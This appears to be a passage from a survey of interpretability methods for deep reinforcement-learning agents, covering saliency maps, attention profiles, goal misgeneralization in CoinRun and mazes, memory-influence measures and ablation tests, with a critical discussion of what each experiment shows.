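Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies, and the game runs the same way each time. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible reading was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, since in a game that always unfolds alike the score says roughly how far the player has got. They altered the display in four ways:

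- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four alterations changed the reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps of 50 runs per condition, mostly because it died early. Some alterations did more damage than others. The saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in normal play. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, because similar maps accompanied quite different results.

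However, the experiment also supports part of the reading, because the score display does affect how the agent plays, as the bright patch suggested. The map could not show how it affects play, since the score looked much the same whether the altered number did a lot of harm or a little. Even the loss of reward doesn't prove that the agent navigates by the score, because any number the network has never seen at that point in a game may disrupt its play. A stronger test would display the score from a later stage and check whether the agent makes the turn that belongs to that stage.

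For maps made by masking objects, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one as insignificant, but the table in their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The relationship is still weak, since a correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. Some of the correlation may arise because saliency counted as zero after an agent died, so lost reward and lost saliency went together.

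In their last case study, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies close to the player were brighter, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. They recorded 1,000 frames of play and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. Then they moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured again. A negative number means that nearer enemies were brighter:

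| Enemy | Object masking, normal play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur, normal play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that neither kind of data shows a substantial correlation. That seems too strong for the blur maps in normal play, where all five enemies were somewhat brighter when near the player. But the pattern almost disappeared once the researchers set the distance themselves. Perhaps the player and the enemies tended to meet in the same parts of the board, and the maps were brighter there for other reasons. Someone watching the saliency video would have seen a real association but misjudged its cause.

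None of this shows whether the agent avoids enemies. To test that, the researcher has to put an enemy in the agent's way and let the game run on. This is difficult in Amidar because, as Tosch and colleagues found, the enemies apparently follow fixed loops stored as a list of positions, so an enemy that a researcher moves will jump back to its loop at the next step. An analyst who missed this might have concluded that the agent ignored the enemy, when the enemy had already moved away. Tosch and colleagues had to replace the rule that moves the enemies before they could start a game with all of them close to the player.

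None of these agents had a recurrent memory. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would not work well on agents that have one, because such an agent may remember the game as it was before. That memory could be useful in testing the Doom agent. If an analyst moved the health pack once, while it was out of view, and the agent walked to the old spot, this would show that it had stored the location.

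### Attention profiles

Most of the maps in the survey came from a few frames and one trained agent. Beylier and colleagues (published November 2025, revised 2026) have gone furthest in turning maps into measurements and connecting them with behaviour. They reduce the saliency maps to one number per object, which they call an attention profile, and track it through training.

The calculation uses 50 recorded inputs, in which the researchers have labelled the pixels of each object, and layer-wise relevance propagation. The first pass divides the output among the neurons of the last hidden layer. The researchers keep the neurons that account for 90 per cent of it. A second pass divides each of those neurons' activity among the pixels. For each object, they then add up

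(the neuron's share of the output) × (the object's share of the neuron)

over all the neurons they kept, and average over the 50 inputs. Suppose that two neurons carry 60 and 40 per cent of the output, and that the ball's pixels supply half of the first and a quarter of the second. The ball's attention is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

Beylier and colleagues compared four training methods on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained ten agents with each method, and all used the same network design. The methods were A2C, PPO, the deep Q-network method (DQN) and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of a single average. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer, a store of past play that training reuses many times.

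In Breakout, all the agents first shifted their attention from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle, before their results improved much. The bricks' share of the profile later rose again to about 60 per cent for DQN and QR-DQN agents, but stayed near 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents all scored around 400 points, so their scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

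The profiles suggested a prediction that could have failed: changing the look of the bricks should hurt the first pair of methods and not the second. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and calculated

(average reward after the change − average reward before) ÷ average reward before.

The result is 0 if nothing changes and −1 if the agent earns nothing. It came close to −1 for DQN and QR-DQN during training and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above it, an area chosen to cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the four agents, so an unfamiliar colour just anywhere on the screen was not enough to cause the collapse.

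They then looked for the cause by training DQN agents with smaller replay buffers. Attention to the bricks fell from about 60 to about 25 per cent, and the agents coped better with the recolouring. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN. This experiment gives stronger evidence than a comparison of finished agents, because a single change in training moved both the profile and the behaviour in the expected direction.

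The experiment shows that some agents depend on how the bricks look, but not whether they use the bricks to aim. Moving a gap would test that better than changing a colour. Still, the results fit the tunnel experiments rather well. The agents trained with A2C and PPO largely ignored the bricks here, and the same two methods produced the agent whose saliency did not follow the tunnel and the agent that hit the same places whatever the layout.

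In a second study, Beylier and colleagues built their own version of Pong with two balls. The first ball scored points as usual. In one variant, the second ball had no effect on the reward, and in another, the agent gained a point for each hit and lost one for each miss. Agents attended mostly to the first ball when the second had no effect on the reward, and mostly to the second when it did. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents usually went for the ball they attended to more, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this pattern. Agents in the first variant also gave some attention to the unrewarded ball and sometimes played it, which suggests that the attention profile reflected a real habit rather than an error in the map.

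Plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, and blurring all produced the same overall patterns, including the attention of DQN and QR-DQN to the bricks, although the sizes of the shares varied. The averaged gradients gave the bricks more weight for A2C and PPO than the other methods did. In a simulated button-pressing task, plain gradients showed a difference in the same direction as relevance propagation, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

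The main limitation is that somebody has to list the objects beforehand. For Breakout the list was ball, paddle, bricks and score. A tunnel is a gap between bricks, so it has no entry, and a profile could not show that an agent attends to one. Distances and speeds are missing for the same reason. An object's size also affects how much attention it receives. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, it received more attention even before training began, so comparing agents on the same inputs is much safer than comparing objects.

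### A paddle that gives away the ball

Even an accurate list of what matters to an agent doesn't show how the agent uses those things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Pong. Saliency maps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which seems sensible. But the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height. Earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents rely on this clue.

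To test for it, Blüml and colleagues overwrite a value in the console's memory so that the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. A person would hardly notice the change, or would find the game easier, but agents trained on the normal game did worse. The altered game is still playable, since *HackAtari* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the same software, reports that agents can learn to play against the motionless opponent if they train on it.

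Making the game easier is a good test because an agent's failure on a harder version may be due to the difficulty. An agent that fails on a version people find no harder was probably relying on something the change took away. Blüml and colleagues asked 128 people to practise one of 15 Atari games, then play the original and an altered version. People did better on 13 of the altered games, slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new. The agents did much worse on most of the altered games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the methods that learn from pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

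A game that is easier for people may still be unfamiliar to a network. A motionless opponent produces screens that the agent has never seen, and the agent might fail for that reason without ever having used the paddle as a clue. Results from agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels partly answer this objection. These agents hardly reacted to changes of colour but still did much worse on most of the games whose rules had changed, so unfamiliar pixels can't be the whole explanation, though unfamiliar combinations of positions could be. A more convincing test would place the opponent's paddle at the wrong height. An agent that reads the ball's position from the paddle should then miss in a predictable direction.

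The same clue exists in the two-ball game that Beylier and colleagues built, where the program keeps the opponent level with the first ball. An agent could therefore locate that ball from the opponent's position while giving the ball itself little attention.

### The moved coin

Replays can mislead in much the same way. The CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues appeared to seek the coin in level after level, but once they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it. It had trained on 100,000 different levels, so it hadn't simply memorised them.

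The number of moved coins an agent collects is weak evidence that it wants the coin unless there is a baseline for comparison, because the coin often lies on the agent's route. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that a standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference of 3.63 points may come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues likewise compared their agent with one for which the coin was invisible.

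They also tried to find out what the agent was pursuing instead. During training, the coin always lay beside a tall wall at the right-hand end, so the agent might have learned to go to the coin, to the wall or to the right. Gradient maps of the value estimate highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin. The researchers thought the maps alone showed only that the wall appeared to matter more, and the coin might still matter somewhat. So they compared the value estimate for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no detectable difference.

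To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The part of the network that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward had learned different things, so an analyst who had read the value map correctly would still have predicted the wrong behaviour. The same problem could affect the Breakout reading by Greydanus and colleagues, who inferred a "tunneling mode" largely from a map of the value estimate.

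### How many moved coins it takes

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the CoinRun result. It also reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level during training was enough to make the agent find coins throughout the level. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels made a large difference.

A few unusual levels do not always help so much. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a maze in which a mouse must find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the agent kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10 per cent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 per cent was enough.

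The same study tested a way to find the revealing levels automatically. The program estimates the agent's regret on each level, which is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets, and trains the agent more often on levels with high regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels come up more and more often. When 1 per cent of levels were unusual, every version of the method produced agents that went for the cheese in the corner maze. The simplest version can only repeat levels that have already turned up, so it doesn't help if the cheese is always in the corner. A version that could edit levels to move the cheese worked even in that case.

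The researchers also made a picture of the agent's results in one maze. They kept the starting point fixed, placed the cheese at each of 122 positions in turn and coloured each square by the reward the agent obtained. The picture looks a little like a saliency map, but each coloured square records the result of a complete game. An agent that heads for the corner is easy to spot because it does well only when the cheese is in the corner or on the way there. The picture covers only one maze layout and one agent per training condition, and it doesn't show what happens inside the network.

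Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, extended such tests to 108 agents. They trained each agent to find an object of a certain shape and colour in small mazes, then trained most of them again with a different object. Afterwards they put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one the agent reached first, across 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects.

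They wanted to know whether the choices were consistent enough to describe as preferences. To find out, they gave each object a score for each agent, so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the rest. Training had not required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never seen together.

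The preferences also depended on the agents' training history. Features of the first object still somewhat attracted the agents after the second round of training, even if the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the final preferences considerably. A researcher who tests an agent only with objects from its latest training could therefore miss a goal left over from an earlier stage.

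In general, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze experiment, where an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The particular shapes and colours may explain the difference, since Brown and Young found that a cross attracted their agents strongly and black hardly attracted them at all.

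## Measuring which past frames affect the present decision

A saliency map of the screen covers only the current frame, but an agent with a recurrent memory may be acting on something it saw a hundred steps ago. Researchers have extended saliency maps to memory, either by changing the whole memory slightly and measuring the effect on the action, or by tracing the effect of each earlier frame separately.

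### Shrinking the memory by one per cent

Greydanus and colleagues tried the first approach in 2018, in a short experiment on their Atari agents. The agents' memory was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent unit similar to the GRU, with 256 elements. The researchers reduced the whole memory vector by 1 per cent, which slightly weakened it relative to the features of the current frame, and measured how much the policy changed. Blurring a region of the memory would have made no sense because neighbouring elements are unrelated.

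In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball met the paddle. In Space Invaders, the role of memory was less clear. The Pong and Breakout results seem to suggest that the agent relies on its memory of the ball's path when it has to hit the ball. However, Greydanus and colleagues noted that the policy might be most sensitive to any change at that moment. One way to check would be to shrink the features of the current frame by 1 per cent at the same steps. If the effect on the policy also peaks just before contact, general sensitivity at that moment would explain the peak better than reliance on memory.

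Even with this check, the method gives only one number per step for the whole memory, so it can't show which earlier frame mattered. It is also a poor test for flags, because an element at 0.9 drops only to 0.891, which the rest of the network would probably still treat as "on".

### Tracing gradients back to earlier frames

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *POPGym Arcade*, developed a method that gives each past frame its own score. The final version of the study appeared at the 2026 ICML conference as *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*. The analyst records a stretch of play with frames o₀, o₁, …, oₙ and takes the network's value estimate Q(n, a) for each action a at the last step. If mₙ is the output of the memory at that step, the chain rule gives the effect of a tiny change in an earlier frame oₜ:

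∂Q(n, a)/∂oₜ = ∂Q(n, a)/∂mₙ × ∂mₙ/∂oₜ.

The first factor measures how sensitive the estimate is to the memory's output. The second measures how sensitive that output is to frame t, through all the memory updates in between.

The second factor is easiest to follow in a MinGRU, a simplified GRU whose update gate z depends only on the current input. At each later step, each element of the hidden state is multiplied by 1 − z before new input is added, so frame t's influence on that element shrinks by the same factor. If z stays at 0.5, about a thousandth of the influence remains after ten steps.

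The gradients can be drawn as a saliency map for each earlier frame. To compare whole frames, Wang and colleagues add up the sizes of the gradients over all pixels p and all actions, then divide by the total for all frames:

g(t) = Σₐ Σₚ |∂Q(n, a)/∂oₜ,ₚ|

share(t) = g(t) ÷ Σᵢ g(i).

Suppose four frames have gradient sizes of 1, 1, 2 and 4, with the current frame last. The total is 8, so the shares are 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Half of the measured influence comes from the current frame and half from the three past frames.

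The recall density is the average of these shares over many recorded episodes. Because episodes differ in length, Wang and colleagues rescale time to run from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last, then group the frames into bins. For agents that learn a policy directly, they define a version that uses gradients of the action probabilities instead of gradients of the value estimates.

Dividing each gradient by the total makes different agents comparable, but it discards the overall size of the effect. Gradients of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 give the same shares as gradients of 1, 1, 2 and 4, even though each frame has a hundredth of the influence.

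### Two versions of every game

A recall density is hard to interpret unless the analyst knows how far back the agent needs to look. Wang and colleagues therefore built ten games, each in a fully observable and a partially observable version. The two versions have the same rules, actions and image format, so the same network can play both.

In Navigator, the agent moves around a board to find a treasure and must avoid explosives. The fully observable version always shows where everything is, while the partially observable version shows the treasure and explosives only in the first frame and then shows only the agent's position. In Battleship, the partially observable version hides the result of every earlier shot except the one under the cursor. In both games, an agent that remembered everything it had seen could reconstruct the full view.

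In the fully observable versions, the current frame contains everything the agent needs to choose well. The network also has a connection that bypasses the memory, so an agent could learn to ignore the past. If it did, almost all of the recall density would fall on the last frame.

### Influence spread over irrelevant history

Wang and colleagues found that, with every type of memory they plotted, a good deal of the density in the fully observable games fell on old frames, including frames from the first two thirds of the episode. This happened even in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the screen shows the positions and speeds of both. They call the pattern value smearing because the network spreads credit for its value estimate over irrelevant past frames.

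They then checked several possible causes of the smearing. In CartPole, it persisted when they set the discount factor to zero, which made the network predict only the immediate reward, so predicting distant rewards cannot be the whole explanation. The main experiments used PQN, which learns value estimates without a replay buffer, but similar patterns appeared with PPO and, in three games, with DQN.

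The recall density may make smearing look worse than it is, because many tiny influences can add up to a large share. For example, if the current frame in a 300-frame episode has a gradient of 1 and every other frame has a gradient of 0.01, the first 200 frames account for about half of the density, although the current frame has a hundred times the influence of any one of them. Whether those small influences matter in practice depends on whether they push the estimate in the same direction or cancel out.

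Old frames described as "irrelevant" are unnecessary, but they can still contain correct information. In the fully observable version of Navigator, the treasure is in the same place in every frame, so a network that locates it partly from old frames gets the right answer. Using old frames does no harm as long as they look like the frames in training.

### What one unusual frame can do

To test how changing a past frame affects the network's later output, Wang and colleagues first recorded an undisturbed episode of CartPole. They then added random noise to one frame, ran the network over the recording again and compared its later value estimates and preferred actions with the originals. All the other frames were the same, so any later difference had to come through the network's memory.

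The noise changed both the value estimates and the preferred action many steps later. In the 2025 version of the study, the preferred action changed in one example 50 steps after the noisy frame but not 100 steps after. In the final version, the action could change at both distances. The researchers found similar effects in PPO agents with two types of memory and in a DQN agent with a third type.

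This experiment is better evidence than the gradients that old frames can affect the agent's choices, because it actually changed the input. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values between 0 and 1, which is enough to hide most of the picture. The agent also never played on from the disturbed frame, so a changed action might have made little difference to the game, or the agent might have recovered a few steps later. The 2025 version describes the experiment as a proof of concept. Counting how often agents drop the pole after milder disturbances, such as a brief flicker, would better measure the practical risk.

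An agent that receives only its last few frames would be harder to disturb in this way, since the noisy frame would soon drop out of its input. But it would also lose useful information from earlier frames.

### Why scores don't measure memory

How well an agent plays when information is hidden is an unreliable measure of its memory, because an agent without memory can sometimes do well. In the partially observable version of CartPole, the cart and pole disappear after the first frame, leaving only arrows for their speeds. At the easy level, Wang and colleagues' memory-free agent scored 0.86, compared with 0.99 for an agent with a linear recurrent unit (LRU).

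Adding memory also changes how the network learns, which can raise or lower the score for reasons unrelated to remembering. Wang and colleagues use the two versions of each game to separate these effects. For a given type of memory, they calculate

observability gap = score with full view − score with partial view

memory bias = score with full view − score of the memory-free agent with full view.

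The observability gap measures how much the agent loses when information is hidden. The memory bias measures how much the memory helps or harms when the agent doesn't need it. Together they account for the score with a partial view:

score with partial view = memory-free score with full view + memory bias − observability gap.

On the easy level of Navigator, the LRU agent scored 0.91 with a full view and 0.44 with a partial one, a gap of 0.47. The memory-free agent scored 0.88 with a full view, so the memory bias was +0.03. The LRU did not hinder learning, but it did not compensate for much of the missing information. Five human players averaged 0.94 in both versions, so the task does not require more memory than people have.

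The averages below come from the published scores for all ten games at three levels of difficulty. Scores in games that allow negative results have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Type of memory | Full view | Partial view | Observability gap | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0 |
| LRU | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| MinGRU | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Gated Delta Network | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
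| Transformer | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 | −0.16 |

With a partial view, the MinGRU and the Gated Delta Network, which stores its memory as a matrix, score almost the same (0.471 and 0.469). The Gated Delta Network plays worse with a full view, but its score drops less when information is hidden, so the similar scores don't show that the two remember equally well.

That doesn't necessarily make it the better memory. On the medium level of Navigator, it scored −0.42 with a full view and −0.29 with a partial one, so its full-view score was already too low to drop much. A small gap is informative only if the agent plays well with a full view, because an agent that learns nothing has a gap of zero. In a game where players repeat a series of cards in reverse order, all five agents in the table scored about 0.26 on the easy level in both versions, while people averaged 0.79 with a full view.

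The table also suggests that value smearing may do little damage in ordinary play, until something unusual happens. The LRU agents spread influence over old frames and were vulnerable to noise, yet with a full view they scored almost as well as agents without memory.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) gives further reasons not to rely on scores. In simulated walking tasks with some measurements hidden, recurrent agents often did better than memory-free agents that received all the measurements. Memory can't have supplied more information than the full set of measurements contained, so something else about the recurrent network must have helped. Wider networks also scored higher. In a maze, the number of game copies run in parallel during training affected the results, even when the total amount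 of experience was the same.

Tao and colleagues call a task "memory improvable" if agents with more information about the game do better than agents with less, other things being roughly equal. They add that comparing an agent with one that sees the whole game can be unfair. In their version of Battleship, the least informed agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A second agent sees all its earlier hits and misses, and a third also sees the ships. An agent can't remember ships it has never hit, so the second agent is the right comparison for a test of memory.

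Most of the games by Wang and colleagues avoid this problem, but Skittles may not entirely. The agent has to dodge falling blocks, and in the partially observable version each block has a 50 per cent chance of being visible in any frame. A block has 11 chances to appear on its way down, so the agent will almost certainly see it at least once. But if the block first appears just above the agent, the agent may not have time to dodge it, even with a perfect memory.

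### Influence and stored content

A frame's share of the recall density, whether large or small, does not indicate what the memory contains. Suppose the network represents whether it has seen a door by a number x, which is 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't, and the next layer converts x into 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−10x)). At x = 1 the output is 0.99995 and the gradient is only 0.0005, because the function has levelled off. If the agent had never seen the door, the output would be 0.5. The frame that showed the door could therefore have almost no share of the density, even though the decision depends on it.

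The result also depends on when the measurement is taken. While the agent is looking for a key, its memory of the door may have no effect on its next move. After it picks up the key, the same memory may determine which way it turns. A gradient taken during the search would miss information that the agent is keeping for later, but a probe could find it.

An old frame can have influence even if the memory stores nothing recognisable from it. The frame may have slightly shifted many elements of the memory, changing the value estimates without representing any object or event. An equal rise in the estimates for all actions also counts as influence, as it does in some screen saliency maps, but the version based on action probabilities avoids this problem.

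The gradient also leaves out effects that pass through the game. If an early frame made the agent turn left, that turn affected what it saw afterwards. The calculation treats the later frames as fixed and measures only the early frame's effect through the agent's memory, so it can assign a small share to a frame that changed the whole episode.

### Replacing an old cue

All of this concerns whether old frames still have influence, but good memory also requires an agent to discard outdated information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, January 2026) tests this with a maze made of a series of corridors. At the start of each corridor, the agent receives a cue to turn left or right at the end. Each new cue replaces the previous one.

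The researchers compared several types of memory, including an LSTM, which learns when to erase information, and Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM), in which old information fades gradually. These are the success rates with corridors of ten steps and with corridors of random length up to ten:

| Corridors | LSTM, fixed length | FFM, fixed length | LSTM, random length | FFM, random length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
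| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When corridor lengths were random, the FFM agent could remember one cue perfectly but failed completely when it had to replace the cue twice. Small errors that add up over several corridors can't explain such a sharp drop. Perhaps the agent had learned to look for a cue from a certain number of steps ago, which works only if the corridors are equally long.

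Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's advantage comes from its gates, which control what it keeps and what it erases. In support of this, a GRU, which has fewer gates, handled changes in corridor length less well than the LSTM, and a recurrent network without gates did worse than both. But in another game, where the agent had to find a single coloured cube, the LSTM succeeded about half the time, while FFM succeeded every time. With three cubes that could jump to new positions, every agent scored zero.

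The study adds good evidence that keeping information and replacing it are different abilities, but that evidence is only behavioural. The researchers trained a new agent for each number of corridors, so the FFM agent may have failed to learn the longer task for reasons other than being unable to update its memory. A version of the maze that showed the current cue all the way to the junction would help distinguish these explanations, much as the fully observable games do.

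The maze would also be a good place to check the recall density, because the correct answer is known. At each junction, the cue for that corridor should strongly influence the agent's turn, and all earlier cues should have no influence. An analyst could reverse an old cue in the recording and see whether the agent's preferred turn changes. If it does, the agent has failed to discard the cue, and the gradients for that cue's frame should show this.

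## Switching off, copying and simplifying parts of the network

Besides changing a network's input, for example by reversing a cue in a recording, researchers can change the network itself. They have removed single features, silenced half of a memory, replaced a memory with a small diagram and moved one agent's memory into another. If an interpretation of a picture is right, it should predict how such a change affects the agent's play.

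### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the clearest tests of this kind. The agent played CoinRun, whose levels contain a coin, stationary buzzsaws and moving enemies. It had no recurrent memory, so its actions depended only on the current image.

The researchers studied the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, and calculated how much each activation contributed to the value estimate. Plain gradients can miss an input whose effect has levelled off, so they used integrated gradients. This method raises all the layer's activations together from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. If F is the rest of the network and aᵢ is one activation,

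contribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × average of ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ as α goes from 0 to 1.

Suppose F depends on a single activation, rises with slope 1 until the activation reaches 0.5, and is flat after that. At an activation of 1, the plain gradient is zero. But the average gradient from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so the contribution is 0.5, which equals the difference between F(1) and F(0).

The researchers then grouped the contributions into a few features, most of which nearly matched a single channel. They named each feature after the image patches that activated it most, such as "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin" or "enemy moving left".

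A name based on a few patches could easily be wrong. To check two of the names, they edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received the feature. If v is the feature's direction among the 32 channels, the edit has the effect of replacing the activations a at each position with

a − (v · a ÷ ‖v‖²) v,

which removes everything along v and leaves the rest alone. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed:

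| Cause of failure | Original agent | Blind to buzzsaws | Blind to left-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit serves as a control for the other. The agent that could no longer avoid buzzsaws still avoided enemies as well as before, so the edit had not simply damaged the network. The one result that fits less well is the eightfold rise in collisions with right-moving enemies after the enemy edit. Hilton and colleagues note that enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise, but the feature might also respond to some right-moving enemies.

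The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20 per cent of levels. Measured against that failure rate, the edit removed about 39 per cent of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws. Further edits raised this to at most about 50 per cent before other abilities suffered. The feature was correctly named, but the network must also have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

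The same edit could have tested some of the researchers' other interpretations. In one frame, the value estimate dropped from 94 to 85 per cent for a single step, and they concluded that the network had mistaken the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. If so, the drop should shrink in the edited network, but they don't report trying this. They also didn't blind the agent to coins. That test would have been interesting because another CoinRun agent usually ran past a coin that researchers had moved.

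How readable the features were depended on the number of levels used in training. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged whether eight features of each network made sense. On average, they accepted 20 per cent of the features after training on 100 levels and 84 per cent after training on 100,000. The judgements were subjective, and for one of the 100-level networks, one researcher accepted 52.5 per cent and the other 8.75 per cent. Hilton and colleagues regard these results as illustrative.

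### Silencing half of a memory

Jaunet and colleagues switched off parts of a recurrent memory, but mainly to find out how much of it the agent needed. They used the agent with 512 hidden elements that gathers health packs and avoids poison. They sorted the elements by activation, kept the top 256 and multiplied the others by 0 throughout the episode. These are the averages over 100 episodes per condition:

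| Memory | Steps survived | Health packs | Poison vials | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 elements | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| Top 256 elements | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |

With half its memory, the agent survived about 2 per cent fewer steps. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that at least 256 elements may be non-essential. That is plausible, but the agent may still use elements that it can do without. For example, if two elements carry the same information, the agent can lose either one but not both.

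The experiment also doesn't show that sorting by activation finds the important elements. It didn't compare the top half with a random half or with the bottom half, so any 256 elements might have worked just as well.

Removing half the elements at once also doesn't test the Doom experts' flags, which came from a different agent with 128 elements, and it couldn't show what any one element represents. Jaunet and colleagues describe the health-pack task as easier than collecting four items in order. An agent that walks towards whatever health pack it can see may do well with hardly any record of the past.

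Multiplying by 0 causes a further problem, because zero may itself carry information. Expert 3's armour element was close to zero when the agent had seen no armour, so setting it to zero could write "no armour seen" into the memory instead of erasing the information.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) avoids setting values to zero for a similar reason. In tests on simulated robots, the researchers fixed the recurrent state at its average from normal runs. This affected agents trained in a standard simulation only slightly, but it significantly affected agents trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulation at random. The average is more typical than zero for many elements, but not for a flag. A flag that is 0 half the time and −0.8 the other half averages −0.4, a value it never takes.

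### How to test one flag

Copying real values from another episode avoids both problems. Expert 1's two elements would be a good first case. They might record that the agent has collected the health pack, or they might respond to a nearby pack that has just gone out of view.

The analyst would start new episodes at a point where the agent has both pieces of armour and still needs the health pack, with the health pack and the soul-sphere in different directions and about equally far away. The analyst would then overwrite the two elements with values from well after a pick-up in another episode. The edit should last for perhaps 20 steps, because the recurrent unit could undo a single change at the next step. A second set of episodes would start after the pick-up and use the opposite edit. The two readings predict different behaviour:

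| Edit | If the elements record "collected" | If they respond to a pack leaving view |
|---|---|---|
| Write later values before the pick-up | Agent goes to the soul-sphere too early | Agent still goes to the health pack |
| Write earlier values after the pick-up | Agent searches for another health pack | Agent still goes to the soul-sphere |

This test needs two controls. Copying values from another episode at the same stage should change nothing if the copying itself is harmless. Changing random pairs of elements by the same amount would show how easily any edit diverts the agent.

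The test would not need a very large number of episodes. If the agent went to the soul-sphere too early in 5 of 100 unedited episodes and 30 of 100 edited ones, the difference would be about five standard errors. If the edit had no effect, the analyst could copy larger groups of elements, but these would also carry over more of what the agent was seeing in the other episode. Researchers have already made similar targeted edits to a Sokoban agent's plans.

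### Replacing the memory with a diagram

An analyst can try to replace the whole memory with something small enough to draw, instead of editing single elements. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), Koul, Fern and Greydanus turned recurrent agents into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a limited number of states, each labelled with an action, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation.

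They recorded the agent's hidden states and screen features during play, then trained two autoencoders to compress and rebuild them. Each unit in the compressed code could only be −1, 0 or 1. To make it easier for units to settle on 0, the researchers used the function

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

which is flat around x = 0. They inserted the autoencoders into the agent so that all its memory and all its screen features had to pass through these codes. If the agent then played worse, they trained it further to match its original action probabilities. Finally, they listed every code that occurred during play as a state and merged states that were logically equivalent.

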